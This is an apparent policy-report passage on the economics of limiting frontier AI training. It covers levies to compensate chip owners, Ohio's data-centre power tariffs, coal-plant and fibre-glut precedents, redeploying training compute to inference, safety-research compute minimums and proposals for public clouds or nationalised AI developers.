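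### What could replace the bill charge for AI?

AI companies have no captive customers and no rate base, because no regulator approved their spending. Utilities' best argument for recovering losses is that they accepted limited profits in exchange for security. That argument counts against AI companies, whose investors could keep everything they earned and priced in the risk of loss.

Securitisation saves electricity customers money because they already owe the utility for the plant. AI customers owe nothing for their suppliers' chips, so a charge on them would be a new cost. Low-interest bonds would reduce that cost, but customers would still be worse off than if investors bore the loss.

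A legislature could nevertheless impose a levy. In *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, Faivre and Cen (2026) discuss taxing AI services, computing or the electricity data centres use, although they want the money to go to oversight and to people harmed by AI, not to chip owners. They note that Virginia has approved what seems to be the first American tax tied directly to data centres' electricity use. Congress could pass a federal tax by a simple majority, which would be easier than passing most other AI legislation.

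The choice of what to tax would matter a lot in a slowdown. The table compares four options, with effects inferred from how each limit would work.

| Levy on | Income during a limit on training | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Sales of AI services | Continues, but falls if prices fall | Customers can use foreign models or run open ones themselves |
| New chips | Nearly ends if companies stop buying | Raises least when owners need it most |
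| Data centres' electricity | Continues while the chips run | Hits computing unrelated to AI, and owners can move elsewhere |
| Power capacity that data centres reserve | Continues even if chips stand idle | The owners would be paying for their own compensation |

A levy on sales looks the most practical, because most proposed limits leave developers free to serve customers. Suppose compensating owners for a training ban cost $180 billion, half the earlier estimate for shutting down the five largest cloud companies' chips with 18 months' notice. Repaying that over ten years at 5 per cent would take about $23 billion a year, or 12 per cent of sales if customers spent $200 billion a year on AI services. If spending then fell to $100 billion, the levy would have to rise to 23 per cent, which would drive away more customers.

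Households keep buying electricity after a coal plant closes, so investors trust the charge on their bills. Income from an AI levy would depend on the industry the government was restricting. Investors would want either a much higher interest rate than Ameren paid or a government guarantee, which would again leave taxpayers liable if the levy fell short.

A levy would also be hard to defend as fair. A start-up with no data centres would have to charge its customers more to compensate Amazon or Microsoft for theirs. Under Order 888, by contrast, a utility could recover its losses only from customers it had spent money to serve. The case for a levy would be stronger if a government had ordered companies to build data centres, but so far Washington has encouraged AI investment without requiring it.

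The gas industry offers a better precedent for the minimum payments that developers owe cloud companies. In the 1980s American pipeline companies owed billions of dollars under take-or-pay contracts for gas that had become too expensive to sell. *Transmission Access Policy Study Group, et al. v. Federal Energy Regulatory Commission*, the D.C. Circuit ruling that upheld Order 888, describes how FERC responded. FERC first let the pipelines' customers buy elsewhere and did nothing about the contracts, and the court sent that decision back. In 1987 FERC divided the cost, reasoning that no one part of the industry was wholly to blame. A pipeline that absorbed 25 to 50 per cent of its loss could recover an equal amount from its customers through a fixed charge, and the rest through a surcharge on the gas it sold or carried.

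Under a similar rule, a developer that owed $10 billion for capacity it could no longer use might absorb $3 billion, charge its business customers a fixed $3 billion and recover $4 billion through a usage charge. The developer would need a law to make customers pay, since most could otherwise leave. A simpler version would split the loss between the developer and its cloud supplier, both of which signed the contract expecting growth.

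### Power lines and plants built for data centres

Securitisation fits the electricity system behind AI much better, because utilities own it, regulators approve it and households cannot easily leave. American Electric Power (AEP), which serves customers in 11 states, raised its five-year investment plan to $100 billion in October 2026, partly to serve data centres. *AEP increases investment plan 30% on generation, transmission spending* (Howland, 2026) reports that the company's contracts with large customers had reached 84 gigawatts, a 22 per cent rise due mainly to a 10.4-gigawatt site that SB Energy is developing in Ohio. If a slowdown left these sites unused, AEP could argue, as the nuclear utilities did, that regulators had approved the spending and that customers should repay it.

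Ohio acted early to keep households from paying that bill. Central Ohio's peak load was about 4,000 megawatts in 2023. AEP Ohio, the local utility, had signed agreements to connect another 4,000 megawatts of data centres by 2030, and developers were proposing 30,000 more, News From The States reported. The company stopped signing new data centre agreements there and in May 2024 asked the Public Utilities Commission of Ohio (PUCO) for stricter terms.

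Two rival settlements followed, according to PUCO (2025). Amazon, Google, Microsoft and an industry association backed one, while AEP Ohio, the commission's staff, Walmart and the Ohio Consumers' Counsel (the state's advocate for households) backed the other. The Counsel argues in *Data Centers in Ohio* (2026) that the technology companies' version would have moved more of the cost to residential bills. The commission adopted AEP Ohio's version in July 2025.

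The terms apply in full to new data centres above 25 megawatts. According to AEP Ohio (2025) and the law firm Vorys, they include:

- a minimum payment for 85 per cent of the capacity in the contract, up from 65 per cent under the previous tariff
- a term of up to 12 years, of which the first four are a build-up period with lower minimums
- collateral from companies without a strong credit rating and ample cash
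- an exit fee equal to three years of minimum charges

Data Center Frontier's *Ohio Sets New Precedent* adds that a customer must wait eight years before it can leave by paying the exit fee. This is another take-or-pay contract, but a regulator wrote its terms, which apply to every new large data centre the company connects.

The commission justified treating data centres differently by citing "systematic, data center industry-wide risks" in its order, as quoted by the electricity research institute EPRI (2025). A deliberate slowdown is such a risk, because it could empty many data centres at once.

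In April 2026, Ohio added a minimum monthly charge for AEP Ohio's new data centre customers, on top of the earlier tariff, according to WYSU's *State utilities commission approves AEP Ohio rate changes* (2026). PUCO (2026) announced in August that data centres returning to the utility's default power supply must give 180 days' notice and pay the full cost of the electricity the utility buys for them.

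Other states have taken similar steps. In September 2025 the Virginia arm of the utility Dominion presented its regulator with a proposal for a separate class of large customers, with 14-year minimum contracts and an exit fee. Missouri approved its own tariff two months later. Ameren, technology companies and the environmental group Sierra Club all supported it, according to the Sierra Club's *Missouri Regulators Approve Consumer Protection Plan for Ameren Customers* (2025), so the industry doesn't oppose every version of these rules.

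Some dispute that the rules help other customers. The Ohio Manufacturers' Association's *AEP Hits Record Earnings, Data Center Tariff Positions AEP for Even More* (2025) argues that the commission had no analysis to support the minimum payments. The association's expert testified that the payments could create several billion dollars of new costs, and AEP told investors that they were raising its revenue. A utility that earns a return on what it builds has reason to welcome contracts that reduce the financial risk of building.

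### What the minimum payments mean for a slowdown

Suppose a data centre contracts for 500 megawatts and the utility charges an illustrative $8 a month for each kilowatt of capacity. The minimum charge covers 425 megawatts and comes to $40.8 million a year. If a limit on AI cut the site's use to 200 megawatts, the owner would still pay $21.6 million a year for capacity it didn't use. Leaving altogether would cost about $122 million.

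These sums are small compared with the cost of the chips. Under Anthropic's chip lease terms, the hardware for a site this size would cost around $4 billion a year. The electricity minimum adds about 1 per cent to that. It would add more where the utility also builds power plants for the site, as utilities do in Virginia and Missouri. At an assumed $2,500 per kilowatt, 500 megawatts of new gas plants would cost $1.25 billion, and repaying that over 15 years at 8 per cent would take $146 million a year, or about 4 per cent of the chip payments. The tariffs therefore add to the fixed payments that make a slowdown harder, but they are unlikely to decide whether one happens.

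Minimum payments for power affect how data centre owners respond to a limit. Under the run-or-close rule, they give an owner reason to keep old chips running for longer, because switching them off saves the cost of the electricity but not most of the capacity charge. The power contract can also last 12 or 14 years, while Anthropic's chip lease lasts five. An owner that must keep paying for power after its first chips wear out has a reason to install new ones and to oppose a lasting limit on buying them.

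On the other hand, the tariffs weaken one of the easiest political arguments against a slowdown, that households would have to pay for the abandoned power lines. They also make companies commit money before the utility builds, which should discourage speculative projects but has not stopped large ones, such as SB Energy's Ohio site.

Households are not fully protected. A power line that costs $300 million and lasts 40 years still has $210 million on the utility's books after 12 years. If the data centre leaves then and nobody else needs the line, other customers may have to pay. The minimum charge also protects them only if the company can pay it, which is why the collateral matters. A regulator could waive the charge if a government had forced the data centre to cut its use, but that would move the cost to other customers.

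Securitisation could reduce the remaining cost. Repaying $210 million over 15 years at Ameren's 4.85 per cent would cost $20.0 million a year, compared with $23.8 million at a return of 7.5 per cent. States could require the data centres that are still running to pay this charge before households do. For a line that served only one company, though, a larger exit fee in the original contract would be fairer than charging either group.

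## Moving compute to other uses

An owner who can put an asset to another use loses less when a rule ends the original one. In the formula for an owner's loss, V is the asset's value in that other use. The larger V is, the less a government has to pay and the fewer creditors it has to fight. Owners of coal plants and telecom networks have had mixed results with conversion. AI chips look easier to redeploy than either, because the machines that train models can also run them.

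### What owners saved from coal plants

Between 2011 and 2019, American power companies stopped burning coal at about 79 gigawatts of capacity, according to the US Energy Information Administration. They retired 49.2 gigawatts outright, converted the boilers at another 14.3 gigawatts to burn gas, and replaced 15.3 gigawatts with new gas plants. Only the boiler conversions, 18 per cent of the total, kept most of the old machinery in use.

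Converting a coal boiler to burn gas is cheap. TransAlta, one of the companies that Alberta paid to give up coal, converted three units with about 1,260 megawatts of capacity for roughly 300 million Canadian dollars, or about C$240 per kilowatt, a fraction of the price of a new gas plant. The conversion saved most of the equipment but much less of the income, because the converted units burn more gas than a new plant does for the same amount of power and so make money only when power prices are fairly high. In 2025 TransAlta took one of them out of service for up to two years.

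An owner whose machinery has no other use still has the land and the grid connection. A 2022 study for the US Department of Energy estimated that a nuclear reactor would cost 15 to 35 per cent less to build on an old coal site than on an empty one, because the builder could reuse the grid connection, the cooling equipment and some of the buildings. On a reactor costing $5 billion, that would save $750 million to $1.75 billion. The coal company would receive only part of this saving, because a builder who kept none of it would have no reason to buy the site.

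Moorburg, the Hamburg plant that closed five years after opening, had cost about 3 billion euros. The city's energy company took over the site, and demolition crews have been clearing it for a 100-megawatt plant that will use electricity to make hydrogen. Shell, Mitsubishi Heavy Industries and Vattenfall had planned the project but withdrew before construction. The coal plant at Brayton Point in Massachusetts closed in 2017, after its owner had spent about $1 billion on pollution controls and cooling towers. The cable maker Prysmian planned a $200 million factory there to supply offshore wind farms, but cancelled it in January 2025, after the prospects for American offshore wind collapsed.

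The Homer City coal plant in Pennsylvania closed in 2023, and two years later its owners announced a gas-fired campus of about 4.5 gigawatts that would use the site's grid connection and power data centres. The AI boom has therefore raised the value of old coal sites, and a halt to data centre construction would lower it again. A halt would also lower the value of data centres' own grid connections, just when their owners were looking for someone else to use them.

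### The fibre glut

The closest precedent in computing is the optical fibre that telecom companies laid in the late 1990s, which cost them over $100 billion, according to IEEE ComSoc's *Big tech spending on AI data centers and infrastructure* (2025). Many executives believed that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days. Andrew Odlyzko, a mathematician then at Bell Labs, found that it was doubling about once a year for most of the boom. A company that planned for the faster rate would have expected traffic to grow more than twelvefold in a year, when it only doubled.

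Shareholders and lenders bore most of the loss. Level 3 had been spending about $110 million a week on its network. It survived, but its shares fell by 95 per cent. Global Crossing, WorldCom and 360networks went bankrupt. Much of the fibre lay unused for over a decade, until video streaming used a large part of the surplus in the early 2010s.

Networks sold for very little in the meantime. Global Crossing listed assets of $22.4 billion when it filed for bankruptcy in January 2002. Singapore Technologies Telemedia then bought 61.5 per cent of the reorganised company for $250 million, which valued the whole company at about $407 million, less than 2 per cent of the listed assets. Level 3 bought Global Crossing in 2011 for about $3 billion including debt. The fibre did turn out to be useful, but mainly to the people who bought it after the original investors had lost their money.

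Chips lose value too quickly to be left unused for ten years, as fibre could be. At a discount rate of 7 per cent, income that starts ten years late is worth about half as much, but the fibre still worked when customers arrived. A chip that loses 30 per cent of its value a year has about 3 per cent left after ten years. Buildings and power lines are more like fibre and could be left unused during a long limit on frontier AI, but an owner would have to find another use for the chips almost at once.

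### A training site that changed jobs

Colossus 1 in Memphis shows how quickly compute can move to other uses. Elon Musk's company built the site to train its own models. Morningstar's *Anthropic strikes SpaceX deal to fuel Claude Code growth* reports that he agreed to lease it to Anthropic because training had already moved to a newer site, Colossus 2. Anthropic's May 2026 announcement, *Higher usage limits for Claude and a compute deal with SpaceX*, said the company would gain more than 300 megawatts and over 220,000 Nvidia GPUs within the month, and that this would directly improve service for paying subscribers. On the same day, Anthropic doubled Claude Code's five-hour usage limits on most paid plans.

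Serving customers makes little use of a training cluster's fast network, because a single rack or less can usually handle a request. This evidently mattered little at Colossus 1, since Anthropic was willing to pay a high price for capacity there during a shortage.

One cluster moved to other uses while everyone else was still training. Finding other uses would be much harder if a limit freed every developer's research chips at once, and whether it could be done depends on how many chips that is.

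### How much compute goes into research

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates from reported figures that OpenAI divided its compute about evenly between serving customers and research and development in 2025. Research had received a larger share in 2024. Anthropic spent more of its 2025 budget on research, about $4.1 billion compared with $2.7 billion on inference (a 60–40 split), according to Epoch AI's reading of press reports.

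Epoch AI found that OpenAI and two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, used only a small part of their research compute for the final training runs that produce finished models. Most of it went to experiments and other development work. A cap on the size of a single training run could therefore leave most research chips busy, with few to redeploy. A rule that stopped all work on stronger models would free about half of a developer's fleet.

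Epoch AI measures AI companies' chip fleets in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would supply the same computing power. Its median estimates for the end of 2025 are 1.74 million for OpenAI, 1.58 million for Google DeepMind, 1.19 million for Anthropic, 1.0 million for Meta's frontier laboratory and 0.6 million for SpaceX's AI business. If half of the total of about 6.1 million was used for research, stopping that research entirely would have put about 3 million H100-equivalents on the market.

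Whether 3 million freed chips is a lot depends on who could use them. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the world had roughly 16 million H100-equivalents of working AI compute at that time, and that the five developers probably used less than half of it. The rest was used to recommend videos and advertisements, run open-weight models, generate images and support research in fields such as biology and robotics. If all these users had taken the freed chips, their supply would have risen by about 24 per cent, but if only customers of frontier models had taken them, those customers' supply would have doubled.

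Google and Meta could move compute most easily, because they already have large non-frontier uses for it. About half of Google's AI compute goes to its cloud business, and outside estimates suggest that in mid-2025 Meta was still using about half of its AI chips to choose what people see on Facebook and Instagram. OpenAI and Anthropic have no comparable business and would have to find customers for nearly all their compute.

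### Would prices collapse?

The effect on prices depends on how strongly customers respond to them. Economists measure this by the elasticity of demand, ε, which is roughly the percentage by which purchases rise when the price falls by 1 per cent. If sellers offer all their capacity and ε stays constant,

new price = old price × (new capacity / old capacity)^(−1/ε)

The table applies this to both estimates of the extra supply.

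| Elasticity | Supply up 24%: price | Supply up 24%: sellers' income | Supply doubles: price | Supply doubles: sellers' income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | −26% | −9% | −63% | −26% |
| 1 | −19% | no change | −50% | no change |
| 1.5 | −13% | +7% | −37% | +26% |

Most of the recent evidence points to an elasticity above 1. Axios' *AI's compute wars* reported in April 2026 that the cost of compute was falling fast while total spending kept rising, because usage grew even faster. But models also improved over that time, and customers would have bought more of a better product even if the price hadn't changed. A limit would remove that source of growth. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said in Big Technology's *Greg Brockman On OpenAI's Plan To Win* that there would never be enough compute in the world to satisfy demand. He had an interest in making that claim, but he supported it by saying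 that only 10 to 20 million people were using AI agents, compared with about a billion using ChatGPT.

Agents could use an enormous amount of computing. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* summarises an estimate that the memory chips shipped through 2027 could run 33 to 171 million agents at once on frontier models. To fill that capacity, 20 million users would each need to keep between two and nine agents working around the clock. A programmer might plausibly do that, but most other people probably wouldn't, so the number of users would have to grow well beyond 20 million.

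Supply would also keep growing without new chips. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that capacity for running agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while compute capacity grew only 2.6-fold, so each unit of compute could do about 1.8 times as much of this work. If efficiency kept improving at that rate during a limit, demand would have to grow by about 80 per cent a year to hold prices steady.

OpenAI's figures show how large a fall in prices a developer could withstand. From August to December 2025 its models brought in about $6 billion and used about $4 billion of inference compute, according to Epoch AI. With research using as much compute as customers did, the total compute bill would have been about $8 billion, $2 billion more than revenue. If the company had sold all of that compute to customers at the same prices, it would have earned $12 billion. Prices could have fallen by a third before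 revenue dropped below the compute bill, and by half before it dropped below the original $6 billion. A fall of 37 per cent, as in the last row of the table, would leave the company slightly short of its compute bill but much better off than when it was doing research.

These figures cover one company for five months and leave out salaries. Still, they suggest that a developer with popular models could keep paying for its compute during a limit, at least for a year or two, while one with few customers would have to rent out its chips at whatever price it could get.

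### Compute for safety research

One of the four limits that the AI Futures Project proposes includes a 25 per cent minimum for published safety research, which would keep part of the freed compute off the market. If a developer raised the share of its chips serving customers from 50 to 70 per cent, the capacity it offered them would rise by 40 per cent instead of doubling. At an elasticity of 1, prices would fall by 29 per cent instead of 50.

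Regulators would struggle to tell safety research from work that makes models more capable, because much research does both and the company knows far more about it than any inspector. The proposal therefore relies on publication for enforcement. Outside auditors with full access to the safety work's records would check that the company had released its results and code. The company could withhold items agreed in advance, such as code that reveals how its model is built, and ask the auditors for further exceptions. It could also meet the minimum by donating compute to safety non-profits.

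A company that must release its code may keep its best methods out of its safety experiments, making the results less informative about the models it sells. The 5 per cent starting level is low enough that it would not be a concern if companies used it all on capabilities, and the group would raise it once the rules work. The group also considers an alternative in which the research stays private and auditors estimate how much the company's models would gain from it. In its projections, the group assumes that a 25 per cent safety allocation would speed up capabilities as much as spending another 5 per cent of compute directly on them.

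A quarter of OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025 was about 436,000 H100-equivalents, more than four times the company's entire fleet two years earlier, which had served its customers and supported all its research. Even 5 per cent, about 87,000, was nearly as large as that earlier fleet. Safety research has far too few people to use that much compute, so in the early months much of it would probably go to experiments that nobody would otherwise have thought worth the money.

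Some safety work uses compute in proportion to how much a model is used, and it could use more than it does now. For example, a company can have a second model read what the first one does and flag anything suspicious. If customers' work takes 70 per cent of the compute, and the second model uses a third as much compute as the first, checking all of that work would take another 23 per cent. A government would have to decide whether this routine monitoring counts towards the minimum, since it protects the public but doesn't teach researchers much.

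### A public cloud and nationalised developers

*After the AI Crash* (Ramzanali, 2026) proposes that public bodies buy the data centres of bankrupt companies and run them as a public cloud. Ramzanali, who directs AI and technology policy at the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, expects a crash to put the sites of neoclouds and special purpose vehicles up for sale at steep discounts, some in court-ordered auctions. He wants Congress to authorise the purchases. The cloud would provide computing to researchers and others free or at a reasonable price. Some public computing already exists. The national laboratories run supercomputers, and the National Science Foundation's pilot programme, the National AI Research Resource, allocates computing time. The pilot relies partly on commercial clouds, which critics say strengthens the largest companies.

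Running such a site would cost a government much less than building one. Epoch AI estimates that a typical one-gigawatt AI data centre takes $38 billion to build and $0.9 billion a year to operate. A public buyer that paid a quarter of the construction cost would spend $9.5 billion. Running the site would then cost less than half a per cent of the roughly $200 billion Congress spends each year on research and development.

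The original investors, though, would already have taken their losses before the sale, as with Global Crossing. Ramzanali warns public bidders not to push up the price, which is sensible for taxpayers but means lenders would recover little more than they would from any other buyer. He designed the plan for a crash, not a deliberate limit, under which a government might want to be more generous. He also mentions a gentler version proposed by Pranav Nathan and Melanie Hsieh, in which companies lease their spare compute to public systems. Owners would keep their machines and some income, and the government could start before anyone went bankrupt. Starting early matters because chips that lose about 3 per cent of their value a month could lose a third of it during a year-long court case.

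Bruce Schneier, a security specialist, and Nathan Sanders argue in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* that frontier models are expensive to train, lose their value within months and face free competitors only slightly behind them, so investors may eventually conclude that the companies will never be profitable. If that happens, Schneier and Sanders want the government to take over the companies as well as their buildings. Research would be run like a national laboratory under congressional oversight, and computing like a water or electricity utility, with local or regional ownership and regulated prices. Executives and investors would get no generous payoff.

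The essay appeared in August 2026, when AI shares were weak. Investors have since become more optimistic, and Anthropic is expected to list at around $2 trillion. A company worth that much would be expensive for a government to take over. Nationalisation is more practical after a company fails, partly because American bankruptcy law lets the company reject contracts it has not finished performing, leaving the supplier with a claim for damages. A government that bought Anthropic while it was healthy would also take on its $900 billion of commitments.

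Public ownership could slow frontier AI development directly. Schneier and Sanders want to replace competing training runs with a decision about how much training is worth its cost to the public. But a government that owned a frontier developer might instead want to speed it up for military reasons. A public cloud would also need limits, because a gigawatt of recent chips is enough to train a frontier model.

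### The capacity stays in place

Chips moved from training to serving customers could be training a new model again within days. By contrast, nobody could burn coal at the Moorburg site again after Hamburg cleared it. The better a conversion preserves the chips' value, the more of them remain available for training.

Suppose a developer used 50 per cent of its compute for research before a limit and 5 per cent under it, and doubled its fleet each year to serve customers. If the limit ended after two years, the developer could raise its research compute tenfold within days by returning to the 50 per cent share, which would be four times the amount it used before the limit. Most of Anthropic's customers could not prevent such a shift, because they pay by use and have not reserved any capacity.

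Some uses are harder to reverse. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) notes that when Amazon, Google or Microsoft sells a developer's models on its own platform, the developer may have no control over the chips and be unable to move them back to research. Such platforms accounted for only about 10 per cent of Anthropic's compute in 2025, but a government could require developers to move more of their capacity there. It could also require hardware changes that restrict chips to inference. The AI Futures Project thinks governments should develop these changes before any international agreement. Either step would make the chips worth less if the limit ends.

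Selling more inference may also speed up progress while the limit is in force. Cheaper access to today's models would give outside researchers more AI labour, including those working on better training methods. A developer could also have its models write large amounts of training data to use as soon as the limit ended, or buy such data from a customer. The AI Futures Project would forbid developers to buy AI-generated data or to train on what customers do with their models, and would rely on auditors and whistleblowers to enforce this. It accepts that engineers would still find ways to run models more efficiently, which would make later training cheaper because training now involves running models many times.

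The same group also sees an advantage in being able to speed up again. It expects China to need a year to catch up with a halted United States, which is longer than the current American lead of four to eight months because Chinese developers learn so much from American models. If China came close, the United States could put its chips back to work on research. Knowing this, a president could agree to a limit without risking the country's position. If the government had instead paid companies to scrap their chips, the country would have to wait for new ones.

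Reversibility also helps if the limit turns out to be a mistake, or if it succeeds. Safety researchers might solve enough of the problem in two years for faster work to be reasonable, and the compute would still be available. Owners would also lose less. Suppose a cluster is worth 100 in training and 60 serving customers, and its owner sees a 40 per cent chance that the government will soon lift the limit. The owner would value the cluster at 0.4 × 100 + 0.6 × 60 = 76, and would resist this limit less than a permanent one, which would leave the cluster worth 60.

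Rival countries, however, would each see that the other could restart within days, and so would have a reason to keep their own chips ready. The danger grows the longer an international limit lasts, because more capacity builds up. The AI Futures Project has proposed "mutually assured compute destruction" for international limits, but considers it much less important for a limit within one country. Destroying chips under an agreement would bring back the loss that converting them to other uses avoids.
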